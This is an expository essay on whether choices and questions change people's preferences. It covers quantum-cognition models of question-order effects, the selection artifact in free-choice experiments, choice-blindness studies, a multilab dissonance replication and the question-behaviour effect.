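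The obvious explanation is that people remember what they said. Khrennikov and colleagues set this aside because they want to know whether the mathematics can describe the behaviour, whatever causes it. Appealing to memory would not make the projection model fit the behaviour, because a person's type already includes her memory of earlier answers.

Their argument relied on what people would probably do. *Quantum Cognition Beyond Hilbert Space I* (2016) noted that experiments had not yet clearly confirmed this kind of repetition. Busemeyer and Wang then tested it with 325 people and 12 pairs of questions that had shown order effects in earlier research. The pairs covered judgments, such as whether election debates were informative, and policy preferences, such as support for affirmative action. People answered question A, then B, then A again, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also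 had them memorise three-digit numbers to make the first answer harder to remember.

Answers to A often changed. For each person, Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of the changes across the 12 pairs. This standard deviation averaged about 10 points, but it was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter. Their model also predicted that the two answers to A would be less closely related in pairs where the answers to A and B were less closely related. Across the 12 pairs, the correlation between these two measures was 0.86.

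Answering B may not have caused the changes. Nobody answered A twice without B in between, so we don't know how much the answers would have varied anyway. Busemeyer and Wang decided against including such a group because the gap between the two answers would have been shorter, making the first easier to remember. They could have kept the gap the same by putting an unrelated question in the middle. The instructions may also have encouraged people to revise their answers. Before repeating A, participants read that they had just thought about B and should say what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT".

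Measurement error could also produce the correlation of 0.86. If people answer some questions less precisely than others, their answers to those questions will correlate less strongly both with their answers to other questions and with their repeated answers to the same question.

The results also do not show that people would often reverse a yes-or-no answer. In Busemeyer and Wang's model, no more than about 10 per cent of people move from one side of the scale to the other, even when the two questions are as different as the model allows. Small movements on a scale are compatible with Khrennikov and colleagues' claim that people would nearly always repeat a yes or a no.

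### A repair and its cost

Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, showed that a more general theory of measurement can combine order effects with perfect repetition. In this theory, a model can specify the probability of an answer separately from how giving that answer changes the person.

In their example, a person can be in four possible conditions, one for each combination of answers she is ready to give to questions A and B. Answering either question makes her ready to give the opposite answer to the other. Someone who starts ready to say yes to both will say yes to whichever question comes first and no to the other. If the first question then comes up again, she repeats her yes.

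This example proves the combination is possible, but it is not a realistic model of voters. Nobody in the example gives matching answers, whereas about 78 per cent of people in the Clinton–Gore poll did. The example satisfies the QQ equality only because the share of matching answers is zero in both orders. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling in biology, cognition* (2023) reports a proof by Ozawa and Khrennikov that the general theory can combine order effects, repetition and the equality.

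With this repair, partial stability no longer holds, because in this example answering A completely determines a person's next answer to B. The example also doesn't require indeterminate preferences. We can describe it with ordinary probabilities if we suppose that each person starts in one of the four conditions and moves to another when she answers.

It also makes the theory harder to test. If answers follow the projection rule, the QQ equality must hold, so data that violate it rule out projection measurements, as Fuyama and colleagues point out. *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making* (Lebedev and Khrennikov, 2018) shows that the equality can fail for one widely used class of more general measurements. It also shows that expanding the context of the questions can, in principle, turn such a model back into a projection model. A theory that allows the equality to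 hold or fail needs some further principle, one that restricts how answers can change people, to explain why the equality holds in so many surveys.

### Classical explanations of the same equality

Wang and Busemeyer argue that classical models do not generally satisfy the equality. A Bayesian model can assign different probabilities to each order, but then nothing connects the two sets of probabilities. A Markov model, in which a person's next state depends only on the present one, can let the first answer influence the second, but it does not require the influence to be balanced. Some classical models do satisfy the equality, however, including simple ones.

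Suppose everyone has fixed opinions about both politicians, but a third of people repeat their first answer when they hear the second question. People whose opinions match give matching answers whether or not they repeat themselves. Of those whose opinions differ, a third give matching answers because they repeat the first. The total number of matching answers is therefore the same in both orders. The order still affects each politician's rating, because Gore loses some supporters who repeat a no to Clinton when Clinton comes first, and Clinton gains some people who repeat a yes to Gore when Gore comes first.

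For example, let 48 per cent of people think both men are honest, 5 per cent only Clinton, 28 per cent only Gore, and 19 per cent neither. The repeating model then gives these percentages:

| Answers | Clinton first: poll | Clinton first: model | Gore first: poll | Gore first: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0 | 49.7 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Yes only to Clinton | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
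| Yes only to Gore | 17.7 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.7 |
| No to both | 28.9 | 28.3 | 21.3 | 20.7 |

Every figure from the model is within 1.3 percentage points of the poll. The starting percentages and the rate of repetition were fitted to the same poll, so this is not an independent test. But the fit shows that the best-known example of the equality does not require indeterminate opinions. If the model also assumes that people stick to their earlier answer when asked the same question again, it produces A-B-A repetition too.

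Repetition cannot explain every order effect. It raises the share of yes answers to one question by as much as it lowers the share for the other, but both shares rose in the racial hostility polls and both fell in the baseball poll. In their 2014 paper, Wang and her colleagues considered a model with repeated answers and warned that the restrictions needed to satisfy the equality could prevent such models from explaining order effects. We could add another influence, such as the first question reminding people of examples of hostility, but the model would then satisfy the equality only if the influences in the two orders happened to balance.

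David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder also proposed classical accounts of these order effects in 2018. Costello and Watts offer another, in which people estimate probabilities from remembered cases but make random errors in counting them. To explain the QQ equality, they add priming, in which an earlier question influences how people answer a later one. They report that experiments support some new predictions of this account.

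Costello and Watts also argue that their model explains results that the quantum model cannot. In their experiments, people estimated the probabilities of everyday events such as different types of weather. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

On average, people's estimates satisfied this rule but broke a similar one. P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should also be zero, but its average was positive.

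Random errors can explain both findings. If people miscount each remembered case with probability d, an event with true probability P gets an average estimate of (1 − 2d)P + d. The first rule adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the extra d's cancel. The second adds two and subtracts only one, which leaves an average of d. These results show that people's answers can follow a precise mathematical rule even when they come from ordinary counting with errors. The results concern probability judgments, so they do not show why someone would change a choice between laptops.

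## Telling a changed preference from a revealed one

To test whether choosing a product changes how much someone likes it, psychologists usually use the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate or rank a set of goods, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank the whole set again.

After a choice, people typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. The sum of these two changes is called the spread of alternatives. If a shopper rates the Toshiba and the Compaq 5 each, buys the Toshiba, and then rates them 6 and 4, the spread is 2. Brehm found more spread after choices between items with similar ratings than after easy choices. For decades, psychologists took such results as evidence that people change their preferences to justify their decisions.

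Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that these experiments would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed.

### A spread without any change

Suppose people rate both laptops 5, but their ratings are imprecise, and the true values are 5.5 for the Toshiba and 4.5 for the Compaq. When they choose, they pick the truly better laptop nine times in ten. Their second ratings average 5.5 and 4.5, whatever they chose. For those who chose the Toshiba, the chosen laptop has gone up by 0.5 and the rejected one has gone down by 0.5, so the spread is 1. For those who chose the Compaq, it is −1. The expected spread is

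0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

The choice only revealed a difference that the first rating had missed, but an experimenter who compares the measured change in ratings with zero will conclude that choosing changed people's preferences. This apparent effect is a selection artifact, because the experimenter uses the choice to decide which laptop's rise counts as positive, and the choice already depends on the preference.

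Chen and Risen prove a general version of this result. They assume that ratings and choices both partly reflect preferences, and that ratings do so imperfectly. People who choose the item they rated higher will then tend to prefer it more strongly to the other item than people who choose the item they rated lower. If the average gap between the items is the same in the second ratings as in the first, it must widen among people who chose the higher-rated item and narrow or reverse among those who chose the lower-rated one, and both changes count as positive spread.

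The proof depends on the average gap staying the same, which is reasonable for items with similar ratings but not for items with very different ratings. If people rate two laptops 8 and 2 when their true values are 7 and 3, and everyone chooses the better one, the gap shrinks from 6 to 4 and the spread is −2. Free-choice experiments mostly use close pairs, where the artifact is positive.

Some experiments included a control group that rated everything twice without choosing, but this did not solve the problem. Researchers usually dropped the participants who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of them. They could not drop the members of the control group who would have done the same, so the two groups were no longer comparable.

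The artifact can also appear without ratings. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom gave four-year-olds a choice between two items they seemed to like equally, then a choice between the rejected item and a third they seemed to like just as much. The children took the rejected item 37 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when the experimenter had made the first selection at random. But if all six rankings of items a, b and c are equally likely, three of them (abc, acb and cab) put a above b, and of those only abc puts b above c. A child who has chosen a over b should therefore choose b over c about a third of the time, even if her ranking is fixed. A partially stable child would do the same, because choices among three items are compatible.

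### Putting the choice last

To measure the artifact, Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing, so the choice could not have caused any spread between the two ratings.

In Chen and Risen's first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints, chose between several pairs, ranked the prints again, and made another set of choices. Everyone chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them between the two rankings and half after the second. The chosen and rejected prints spread apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in the traditional way, dropping people from only one group, they got a significant but spurious effect.

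The students in this experiment made 12 choices and knew they would receive only one of the prints they chose, so they may have had little reason to justify any particular choice. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen told 100 students that they would definitely receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when students chose after the first ranking and 0.94 when they chose after both (p = 0.06).

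In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated participants with fixed preferences to find out how random error at each stage affects the artifact.

- Error in the first rating increases the artifact, because items with the same rating can then have very different true values.
- Error in the choice reduces it. If people in the laptop example chose the better laptop only six times in ten, the expected spread would be 0.2, and if they tossed a coin it would be zero.
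- Error in the second rating hides the true difference between the items. Increasing the error in both ratings therefore makes the artifact grow at first and then shrink.

The simulations also reproduced Brehm's pattern of a clear spread after hard choices and almost none after easy ones. Easy choices produced little spread because they reveal little that the first ratings had not already shown. So a larger spread after hard choices is not by itself evidence that choosing changes preferences.

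### What the corrected comparison leaves open

The usual correction is to subtract the spread in the rate-rate-choose group from the spread in the rate-choose-rate group. This removes the artifact if the choice is equally informative in both groups. That seems to have been true in Chen and Risen's first experiment, where 30 per cent of one group and 28 per cent of the other chose the print they had first ranked lower.

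But drifting tastes can also make the groups differ. Suppose people rate two laptops equally at first, and by the second stage everyone favours one of them by 1 point. Before the third stage, their tastes shift by 2 points, with half shifting towards the favourite and half towards the other laptop. If they choose at stage two and rate at stage three, half rate the chosen laptop 3 points higher and half rate it 1 point lower, so the average spread is 1. If they rate at stage two and choose at stage three, half choose the laptop they rated 1 point higher and half choose the one they rated 1 point lower, so the average spread is zero. In the corrected comparison, this difference would look like an effect of choosing, though choosing had no effect. Tastes are unlikely to shift this much within an hour, but smaller shifts can have a similar effect if some people are nearly indifferent. Chen and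 Risen mention drift as one possible explanation for the result of their second experiment.

The comparison also can't separate picking an item from thinking about the pair, since the control group does neither before the second rating.

Other corrections have their own weaknesses. Izuma and Murayama discuss a 2012 experiment in which people rated two items, a and b, equally, then chose between a and an item they had rated higher, and between b and an item they had rated lower. Most people therefore rejected a and chose b. The main analysis left out anyone who chose differently, which brought back the selection problem. A second analysis included everyone and classified the items by the expected choices. There was still a spread, but this analysis could not show how large the true effect was. Researchers can also make the choice uninformative about preferences, for example by having people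 choose blindly.

### How large is the remaining effect?

Researchers compare such experiments using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected results and found an average d of 0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 uncorrected results had found 0.61.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. The average effect size was d = 0.40 (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They used several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, and found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect.

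This is strong evidence that people's ratings change more when they make a choice after the first rating and before the second. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, the difference was 1 place and the standard deviation was about 2.6, so d was about 0.38, close to the later average. The experiment was probably too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. But combining many studies does not remove a bias they share, so if drift affects the corrected comparison, it could affect the average too.

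The effect may also depend on how researchers measure preferences. In *Endogenous Formation of Preferences* (Voigt, Murawski and Bode, 2017), one group rated how much they liked snacks, while another said how much they would pay for them, up to 4 Australian dollars. For some snacks, the second group knew that their bids could count in an auction after the experiment. The auction set a random price, and a participant who had bid at least that much bought the snack at that price. Her best strategy was to bid what the snack was worth to her, because she could miss a good price if she bid less and overpay if she bid more.

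The table gives the spreads after hard choices in this experiment and in Chen and Risen's two.

| Measure | Choice between the ratings | Choice last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Risen, first experiment (places) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Chen and Risen, second experiment (places) | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Voigt and colleagues, liking (8-point scale) | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Voigt and colleagues, bids for snacks on sale (dollars) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

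Bids changed substantially when people made choices between their first and second bids, but liking ratings showed no effect of choosing. One likely reason is that the ratings were much less reliable. First and second liking ratings correlated at only 0.13, compared with 0.87 for bids on snacks that were for sale. The simulations suggest that unreliable ratings can produce a large artifact and make a real change harder to detect.

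In this experiment, bids for snacks that were not for sale changed almost as much as bids for snacks that were. When Voigt and colleagues gave the two kinds of snack to separate groups, only the group bidding on snacks for sale showed clear changes for both chosen and rejected items. They concluded that a choice changes preferences when it has real consequences. However, they analysed each group separately, which gives weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the groups directly.

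Neither experiment found an effect for easy choices. This fits both partial stability and theories in which people change their preferences to justify difficult decisions.

### A problem for minimal disturbance

After the first rating, one group chooses and then rates again, while the other rates again and then chooses. A fixed type cannot explain a real difference between these two orders, and partial stability may not explain it either. We can treat the choice and the second rating as two questions, "Do you choose the Toshiba?" and "Do you rate the Toshiba higher?" If both are ideal measurements, the QQ equality requires the same share of people to give matching answers in each order, so choosing first should not make more people rate their chosen laptop higher.

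In Chen and Risen's first experiment, about 87 per cent of those who chose before the second ranking ranked the chosen print higher, compared with 90 per cent of those who chose afterwards. This fits the equality, but each group had only 40 people. The larger spread that Enisman and colleagues report would be a problem for minimal disturbance if it came from more people favouring their chosen item. It would be less of a problem if the same share favoured it by a wider margin, because the equality does not restrict the margin.

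The test is approximate, because ranking 15 prints reveals much more than a yes-or-no comparison of two, and people make other judgments in between. Researchers could improve it by asking people, immediately before or after the choice, which of the two items they like more, and reporting how often the answers match.

### During the choice or after it

If people change their preferences to justify a decision, the change should come after the decision. But someone torn between two snacks may reconsider how much she likes each one while deciding.

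*Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences* (Voigt, Murawski and colleagues, 2019) looked for signs of this in brain scans of 22 people. Activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the precuneus during hard choices predicted how much people later changed their bids. This relationship was absent when the choice came after both bids, which suggests that the selection artifact was not responsible. However, the researchers acknowledge that the activity may reflect some other process strongly correlated with the change in value.

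The researchers also tracked eye movements. People looked for an average of 694 milliseconds at the snack they chose and 635 milliseconds at the one they rejected. The longer they looked at the chosen snack compared with the other, the more they later bid for it. This could mean that looking at a snack made them value it more, or that they looked longer at the one they already slightly preferred. The eye-movement analysis did not correct for the selection artifact.

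Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, measured preferences while people were choosing. Their 178 participants rated 100 snacks from 1 to 100, chose between the two snacks in each of 50 pairs, and rated the snacks again. One group clicked on the snack they preferred. A second group rated both snacks on sliders and then clicked on one. A third used only the sliders, and the higher rating counted as their choice.

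| How people chose | Spread during the choice | Spread by the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Click only | not measured | 2.1 |
| Sliders, then click | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Sliders only | 6.5 | 2.2 |

The values people placed on the options seemed to move apart before they reported a choice, then partly back together. People chose faster and felt more confident when the gap during the choice was larger. Lee and Holyoak conclude that temporary changes in value make decisions easier. But they accept that people may have already decided before moving the sliders, or exaggerated the gap to make their choice clear.

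The sliders-only figure may also partly reflect random error. Suppose someone likes two snacks equally and has given them the same first rating, but her slider settings vary at random. Whichever snack gets the higher setting counts as her choice, so the spread is positive by definition. At the final rating, the random difference disappears, which looks like a temporary change in preference. The problem is less severe when people also click on a snack, though 91 per cent of their clicks matched the higher slider. Lee and Holyoak used simulations to argue that random error could not explain all of their results, but it could still explain part of the apparent rise and fall.

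A preference change just before the decision is as much evidence against complete stability as one just after it, but the timing affects how to design a control. If deliberation causes the change, the preferences of people who consider both snacks without choosing should change too.

### How long it lasts, and whether people must remember

A lasting spread can also be misleading. If the choice revealed a lasting taste, the artifact will last as long as the taste does.

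Older experiments without the correction gave different results for how long the effect lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one in which people's ratings of books stayed spread apart for 30 minutes. In another, which used jobs, the ratings had not spread immediately after the choice. The rejected job gained appeal after 4 minutes, the chosen job gained appeal after 15, and the effect was gone after 90.

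Tali Sharot and her colleagues tested a much longer period in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012). Participants rated holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between them, and rated them again immediately and 2.5 to 3 years later. The researchers report that choices altered preferences at both times. Izuma and Murayama doubt this because the control choices took place three years after the experimental ones and may have contained a different amount of random error. They also note that the study reports a significant difference from the control condition only for the immediate change.

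By contrast, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found no differences in ratings of faces two weeks after people had chosen between them. The experimenters sometimes misled people about which face they had chosen, so the study is not a direct replication. The evidence is therefore much better for a change lasting minutes than for one lasting years.

The artifact also affects research on memory. In a 2001 study, patients with amnesia showed a spread of alternatives, which suggested that a choice can change people's preferences even if they don't remember making it. But Chen and Risen's control participants also showed a spread, before they had made any choice to remember.

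Later studies with a control condition suggest the opposite. In the brain-scanning experiment, Voigt and colleagues asked people which snacks they had chosen and whether they were certain or guessing. Choosing changed the bids only for snacks that people correctly remembered choosing or rejecting, about a third of them. *Where do our preferences come from?* (Voigt, 2022) cites two other studies with the same result.

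A link between remembering a choice and a change in preference does not prove that remembering causes the change. Paying more attention to a choice could both alter a person's preferences and make the choice easier to remember. But if the change does require memory, there is less reason to think that choosing permanently alters a person's tastes. She may instead recall what she chose and adjust her rating to match.

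### The same problem in economics

Economists also need to separate what a choice reveals about preferences from what it changes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out in *Does choice change preferences?* that economic analysis depends on recovering preferences from choices and then using them to predict further choices. If someone who bought a Toshiba last time is more likely to buy one again, she may have liked Toshibas all along, or the first purchase may have made the second more likely.

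The economist James Heckman studied this problem in work published in 1981, some of it on employment. He distinguished heterogeneity (lasting differences between people) from state dependence (the effect of a past choice or experience on later ones). An analyst who fails to account for all the lasting differences will find spurious state dependence. In a free-choice experiment, the first ratings are meant to account for those differences, but they do so imperfectly, which produces the artifact.

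A longer record of purchases may not help. Suppose every shopper starts out equally likely to buy a Toshiba or a Compaq, and each purchase makes her more likely to buy the same brand again. We can picture this as a bag with one ball for each brand. She draws a ball at random, buys that brand, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind. The probability that her next purchase is a Toshiba is 2/3 after one Toshiba and 3/4 after two in a row.

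Now suppose that purchases change nothing, but each shopper has her own fixed probability of buying a Toshiba, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Shoppers with a high probability are more likely to have bought a Toshiba the first time. The average probability of buying another is therefore 2/3 among shoppers whose first purchase was a Toshiba, and 3/4 among those whose first two purchases were. Any given sequence of purchases is equally common in both populations, even though past purchases affect later ones in only one of them.

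To tell a changed preference from a revealed one, an economist has to make further assumptions or find something that influences the first purchase but has no other effect on later ones. A one-day discount on Toshiba laptops might work. If purchases have no lasting effect, Toshiba's share of later sales should return to what it would have been without the discount. If it stays higher, the extra purchases probably affected later ones, although shoppers may have just learned that they like the laptop.

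## Randomising the choice, or whether a question is asked at all

A one-day discount changes what people buy for a reason unrelated to their tastes. An experimenter can do this more directly by randomly deciding which option a person will choose.

In the laptop example, both laptops have first ratings of 5, and their true values are 5.5 and 4.5. If a coin decides which laptop each shopper chooses, half choose the better one, for a spread of 1, and half choose the worse one, for a spread of −1. The average is zero, so the selection artifact is gone. If choosing adds 0.3 to the value of the chosen laptop and takes 0.3 from the other, the two spreads become 1.6 and −0.4. Their average is 0.6, which is exactly the effect of choosing.

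It is hard to randomise what people choose while still letting them make the choice. Some researchers make the answer obvious in advance, and others hide the options or mislead people about what they chose. Researchers can also leave the choice alone and randomise something around it, such as whether people have to choose at all.

### Choices with an obvious answer

The mere choice effect is people's tendency to like an option more just because they chose it, even if the choice revealed nothing about their tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested it with lotteries in a preregistered online experiment, which the journal reviewed before they collected any data.

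Each participant first made eight choices, each between a target lottery and an alternative. One target offered a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and £1.50 otherwise. Participants were randomly assigned to see alternatives that were either plainly worse than the target, such as a 27 per cent chance of £4.70 and £1.50 otherwise, or plainly better, such as the same lottery with a 37 per cent chance. Anyone who wants more money will choose the target in the first case and reject it in the second, whatever their attitude to risk. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as a 38 per cent chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. One of the 16 choices, picked at random, determined the participant's payment.

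The 298 people who had chosen the targets picked them again in an average of 6.05 of the eight later choices, compared with 6.02 for the 288 people who had rejected them and 6.06 for a further 95 who had not seen them before. The estimated effect of having chosen a target was 0.4 percentage points, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to +4 points. The effect was not significant in the harder pairs either, where a small change in value should have been most likely to change the decision.

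The sample was slightly smaller than planned. Alós-Ferrer and Granic wanted 650 people, which would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. But they had promised to exclude anyone who ever chose a plainly worse lottery, and 132 people did. Including those people did not change the result.

This is good evidence against the idea that people come to like whatever they choose, but it does not help us decide between complete and partial stability. Someone who is certain to take the better lottery has no hesitation to resolve, so both assumptions predict that the choice will have no effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that choices involving a real trade-off might change preferences, and those are the choices where the two assumptions can make different predictions.

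### Infants and hidden options

*When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with a total of 189 infants too young to talk. According to Medical Xpress (2020), a baby first chose one of two toys. The researchers then offered her the toy she had left behind and a new one, and babies reliably chose the new one. When the researchers decided which toy the baby would play with first, this pattern disappeared.

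The researchers conclude that the babies' preferences had changed, and that neither novelty nor an existing attitude to the toys explains the pattern. But the comparison with the researchers' own choice does not establish this, because fixed tastes alone would lead babies to prefer the new toy when they chose first, but not when a researcher picked the first toy at random. The same problem arose with the four-year-olds described earlier. Using toys that babies like equally on average doesn't remove it, because each baby can still have a favourite.

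In a blind choice, a child can't see the options, so her choice can't reveal which one she already prefers. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) gave blind choices to young children and capuchin monkeys, and found that their later preferences still followed their choices. There was no such effect when they had no opportunity to choose. Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022) found that blind choices affected the preferences of two-year-olds but not of infants. The infants in the seven experiments may therefore have shown tastes they already had.

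Blind choices can affect adults too. In 2010, Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly appeared on a screen too briefly to see. The screen actually showed nonsense symbols. The researchers then revealed two destinations and told people which one they had chosen. People later rated the "chosen" destination higher than before, but did not rate the other one lower.

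One objection to these experiments is that picking between unseen options is hardly a choice. A chooser can't settle a hesitation between Greece and Thailand if she doesn't know that those are the options. Whatever changes her ratings must happen afterwards, when she finds out what she has supposedly chosen.

### Receiving the face you rejected

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used it to test whether people come to prefer what they wrongly believe they chose.

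Forty people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, each for four seconds, and said which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six, selected at random, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only a third of the swaps, including those they reported after the experiment. Participants also rated both faces in each of the six pairs, chose from all 15 pairs again, and finally rated every face on its own.

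When people had received the face they chose, they chose it again 93 per cent of the time. After a swap, they repeated their original choice 57 per cent of the time, or 44 per cent if they had not noticed the swap.

Because the swaps were random, the face a person received did not depend on which one she preferred. If receiving a face had no effect, she would choose it in the second round half the time. People chose the face they had received about 68 per cent of the time, which is the average of 93 per cent without a swap and 43 per cent with one. This comparison includes the swaps that people noticed, so it doesn't depend on deciding whom to exclude.

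In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues checked whether people had simply looked longer at the swapped face. They openly gave 20 people some of the faces they had rejected and had them look at these for ten seconds. These people repeated their original choice 78 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for another 20 people after a secret swap. The difference was only just significant, and the test probably overstates the strength of the evidence because it treated each choice as independent, although each person made several.

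The participants also had to explain their supposed choices, and Johansson and colleagues could not separate the effect of explaining from that of the false belief. Explaining does seem to matter. In the group's later experiments on political attitudes, false feedback about people's answers changed their attitudes more if they also argued for the answer they had not given. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) also discusses choice blindness in risky choices.

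These experiments separate choosing an option from believing that one has chosen it, and the belief seems to have more influence. Someone who chose the first face, and then received and defended the second, was nearly as likely to choose the second next time. This is awkward for a theory in which choosing settles a preference. The result could still fit partial stability if explaining a choice counts as a further, incompatible measurement, but we couldn't have predicted that from the theory. A defender of complete stability could reply that people who are unsure of their own taste may treat the choice they think they made as evidence about it, even though they didn't make that choice.

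### Choosing or just clicking

If some people choose and others don't, researchers can compare their later preferences without knowing which option anyone chose. Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021), in *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model*, presented pairs of restaurant gift cards in one experiment and pairs of gambles in another, with real payoffs in both. On some trials people chose one of the two options, and on others they only clicked a button. Up to about a minute later, they rated on a scale how strongly they preferred one option over the other. The analysis used only the strength of the preference, which was how far the rating was from the middle of the scale.

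With the gift cards, people who had made a choice had weaker preferences after a 9-second delay, by 1.25 points on a 30-point scale, but stronger ones after 18 seconds, by 1.70 points. The effect alternated similarly with the gambles, at somewhat different times.

Standard models of decision-making do not predict this. In those models, a person always has a definite preference, and making a choice does not change the average strength of her later preferences. Her preference gradually moves towards one option as she considers the evidence. Kvam and colleagues got a better fit from a model that combines this gradual movement with a process in which a choice makes an indefinite preference definite.

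The differences were small. For the gift cards, Kvam and colleagues report a largest gap of 2.80 points between the fitted curves, or d = 0.44, but dividing 2.80 by their standard deviation of 8.62 gives 0.32. For the gambles, the largest gap was d = 0.13. Taking the largest gap along a fluctuating curve tends to exaggerate the effect.

They also conclude that choosing made preferences steadier. The gift card results support this, as average strength varied over time by 3.50 points after a choice and 5.28 points without one. With the gambles, though, the reported variation was greater after a choice (1.07 points) than without one (0.56 points).

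Measuring only the strength of a preference avoids the selection artifact, but it misses some changes. If someone strongly prefers one gift card and later prefers the other just as strongly, her score stays the same. The comparison could also underestimate the effect of choosing, because people who only have to click may make up their minds anyway.

### Freedom to refuse

In experiments on induced compliance, researchers persuade people to say or do something that conflicts with their attitudes, then check whether the attitudes change. In the most famous one, published in 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students later rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was 1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05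 among those paid $20, and −0.45 in a control group that did not have to lie.

Festinger and Carlsmith attributed the result to cognitive dissonance. A student who lied for $20 had an obvious reason to lie, while one who lied for $1 could feel better about it by deciding that the tasks had been interesting. The researchers assigned the payments at random, which avoids the artifact in free-choice experiments. But each group had only 20 students, and the researchers excluded 11 others, including some who refused the money. Such exclusions can bias a comparison if the people who refuse to go along are the least likely to change their minds.

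Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they earned. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a 1983 experiment of this kind, which had found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with ten students per group. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries.

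Most students in two of the groups had to argue for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenter reminded one of these groups that taking part was voluntary and just told the other to begin. A third group, which received the same reminder, suggested other topics for the university to investigate. Everyone then rated their support for the unpopular policy from 1 to 9. The table shows the results for the main analysis, which included about 3,800 students.

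| Group | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded of their freedom | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Argued for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded of their freedom | 6.91 | 2.14 |

The reminder made students feel freer, as intended, but made no difference to their attitudes. Arguing for the policy made a difference of about half a point. The main analysis included students who had disobeyed the instructions, and leaving them out gave the same pattern.

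Critics replied that the students who were told to begin still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, agree that this might matter. But they found nine earlier studies in which the supposedly unfree participants felt even freer, and researchers had still taken those results as support for the theory. They also point out that none of the earlier experiments they list averaged more than 70 people per group, compared with nearly 1,300 in the replication.

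The replication undermines the broader claim that people change their attitudes because they acted freely, but it does not directly show that Festinger and Carlsmith's result was wrong, because it did not use their boring tasks. A simpler explanation for the effect of arguing for the policy is that students persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons for it. Dissonance may have contributed, since students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other topics. However, among those who argued for it freely, the ones who felt most uncomfortable supported it least, which we would not expect if people changed their attitudes to relieve the discomfort.

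### Questions on their own

A question can affect people even if it doesn't ask them to choose anything. In 1993, Ido Erev, Gary Bornstein and Thomas Wallsten reported that people who first had to state the probabilities of uncertain events made worse decisions than people who did not. Stating a probability may have changed how they approached the decision without changing what they wanted.

Many more experiments have tested the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about something they might do makes them more likely to do it. For example, researchers might send a random half of a group a questionnaire asking whether they intend to have a flu vaccination, and then check who gets vaccinated.

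Early results suggested a modest effect. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and Miles, 2016) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of d = 0.24. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) covered only randomised trials of health behaviour. The questions in these trials were about past behaviour as well as intentions. Across 43 studies with more than 104,000 people, the average effect was 0.06 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). If half of a group would have been vaccinated without being asked a question, an effect of that size would raise the share to between 52 and 53 per cent.

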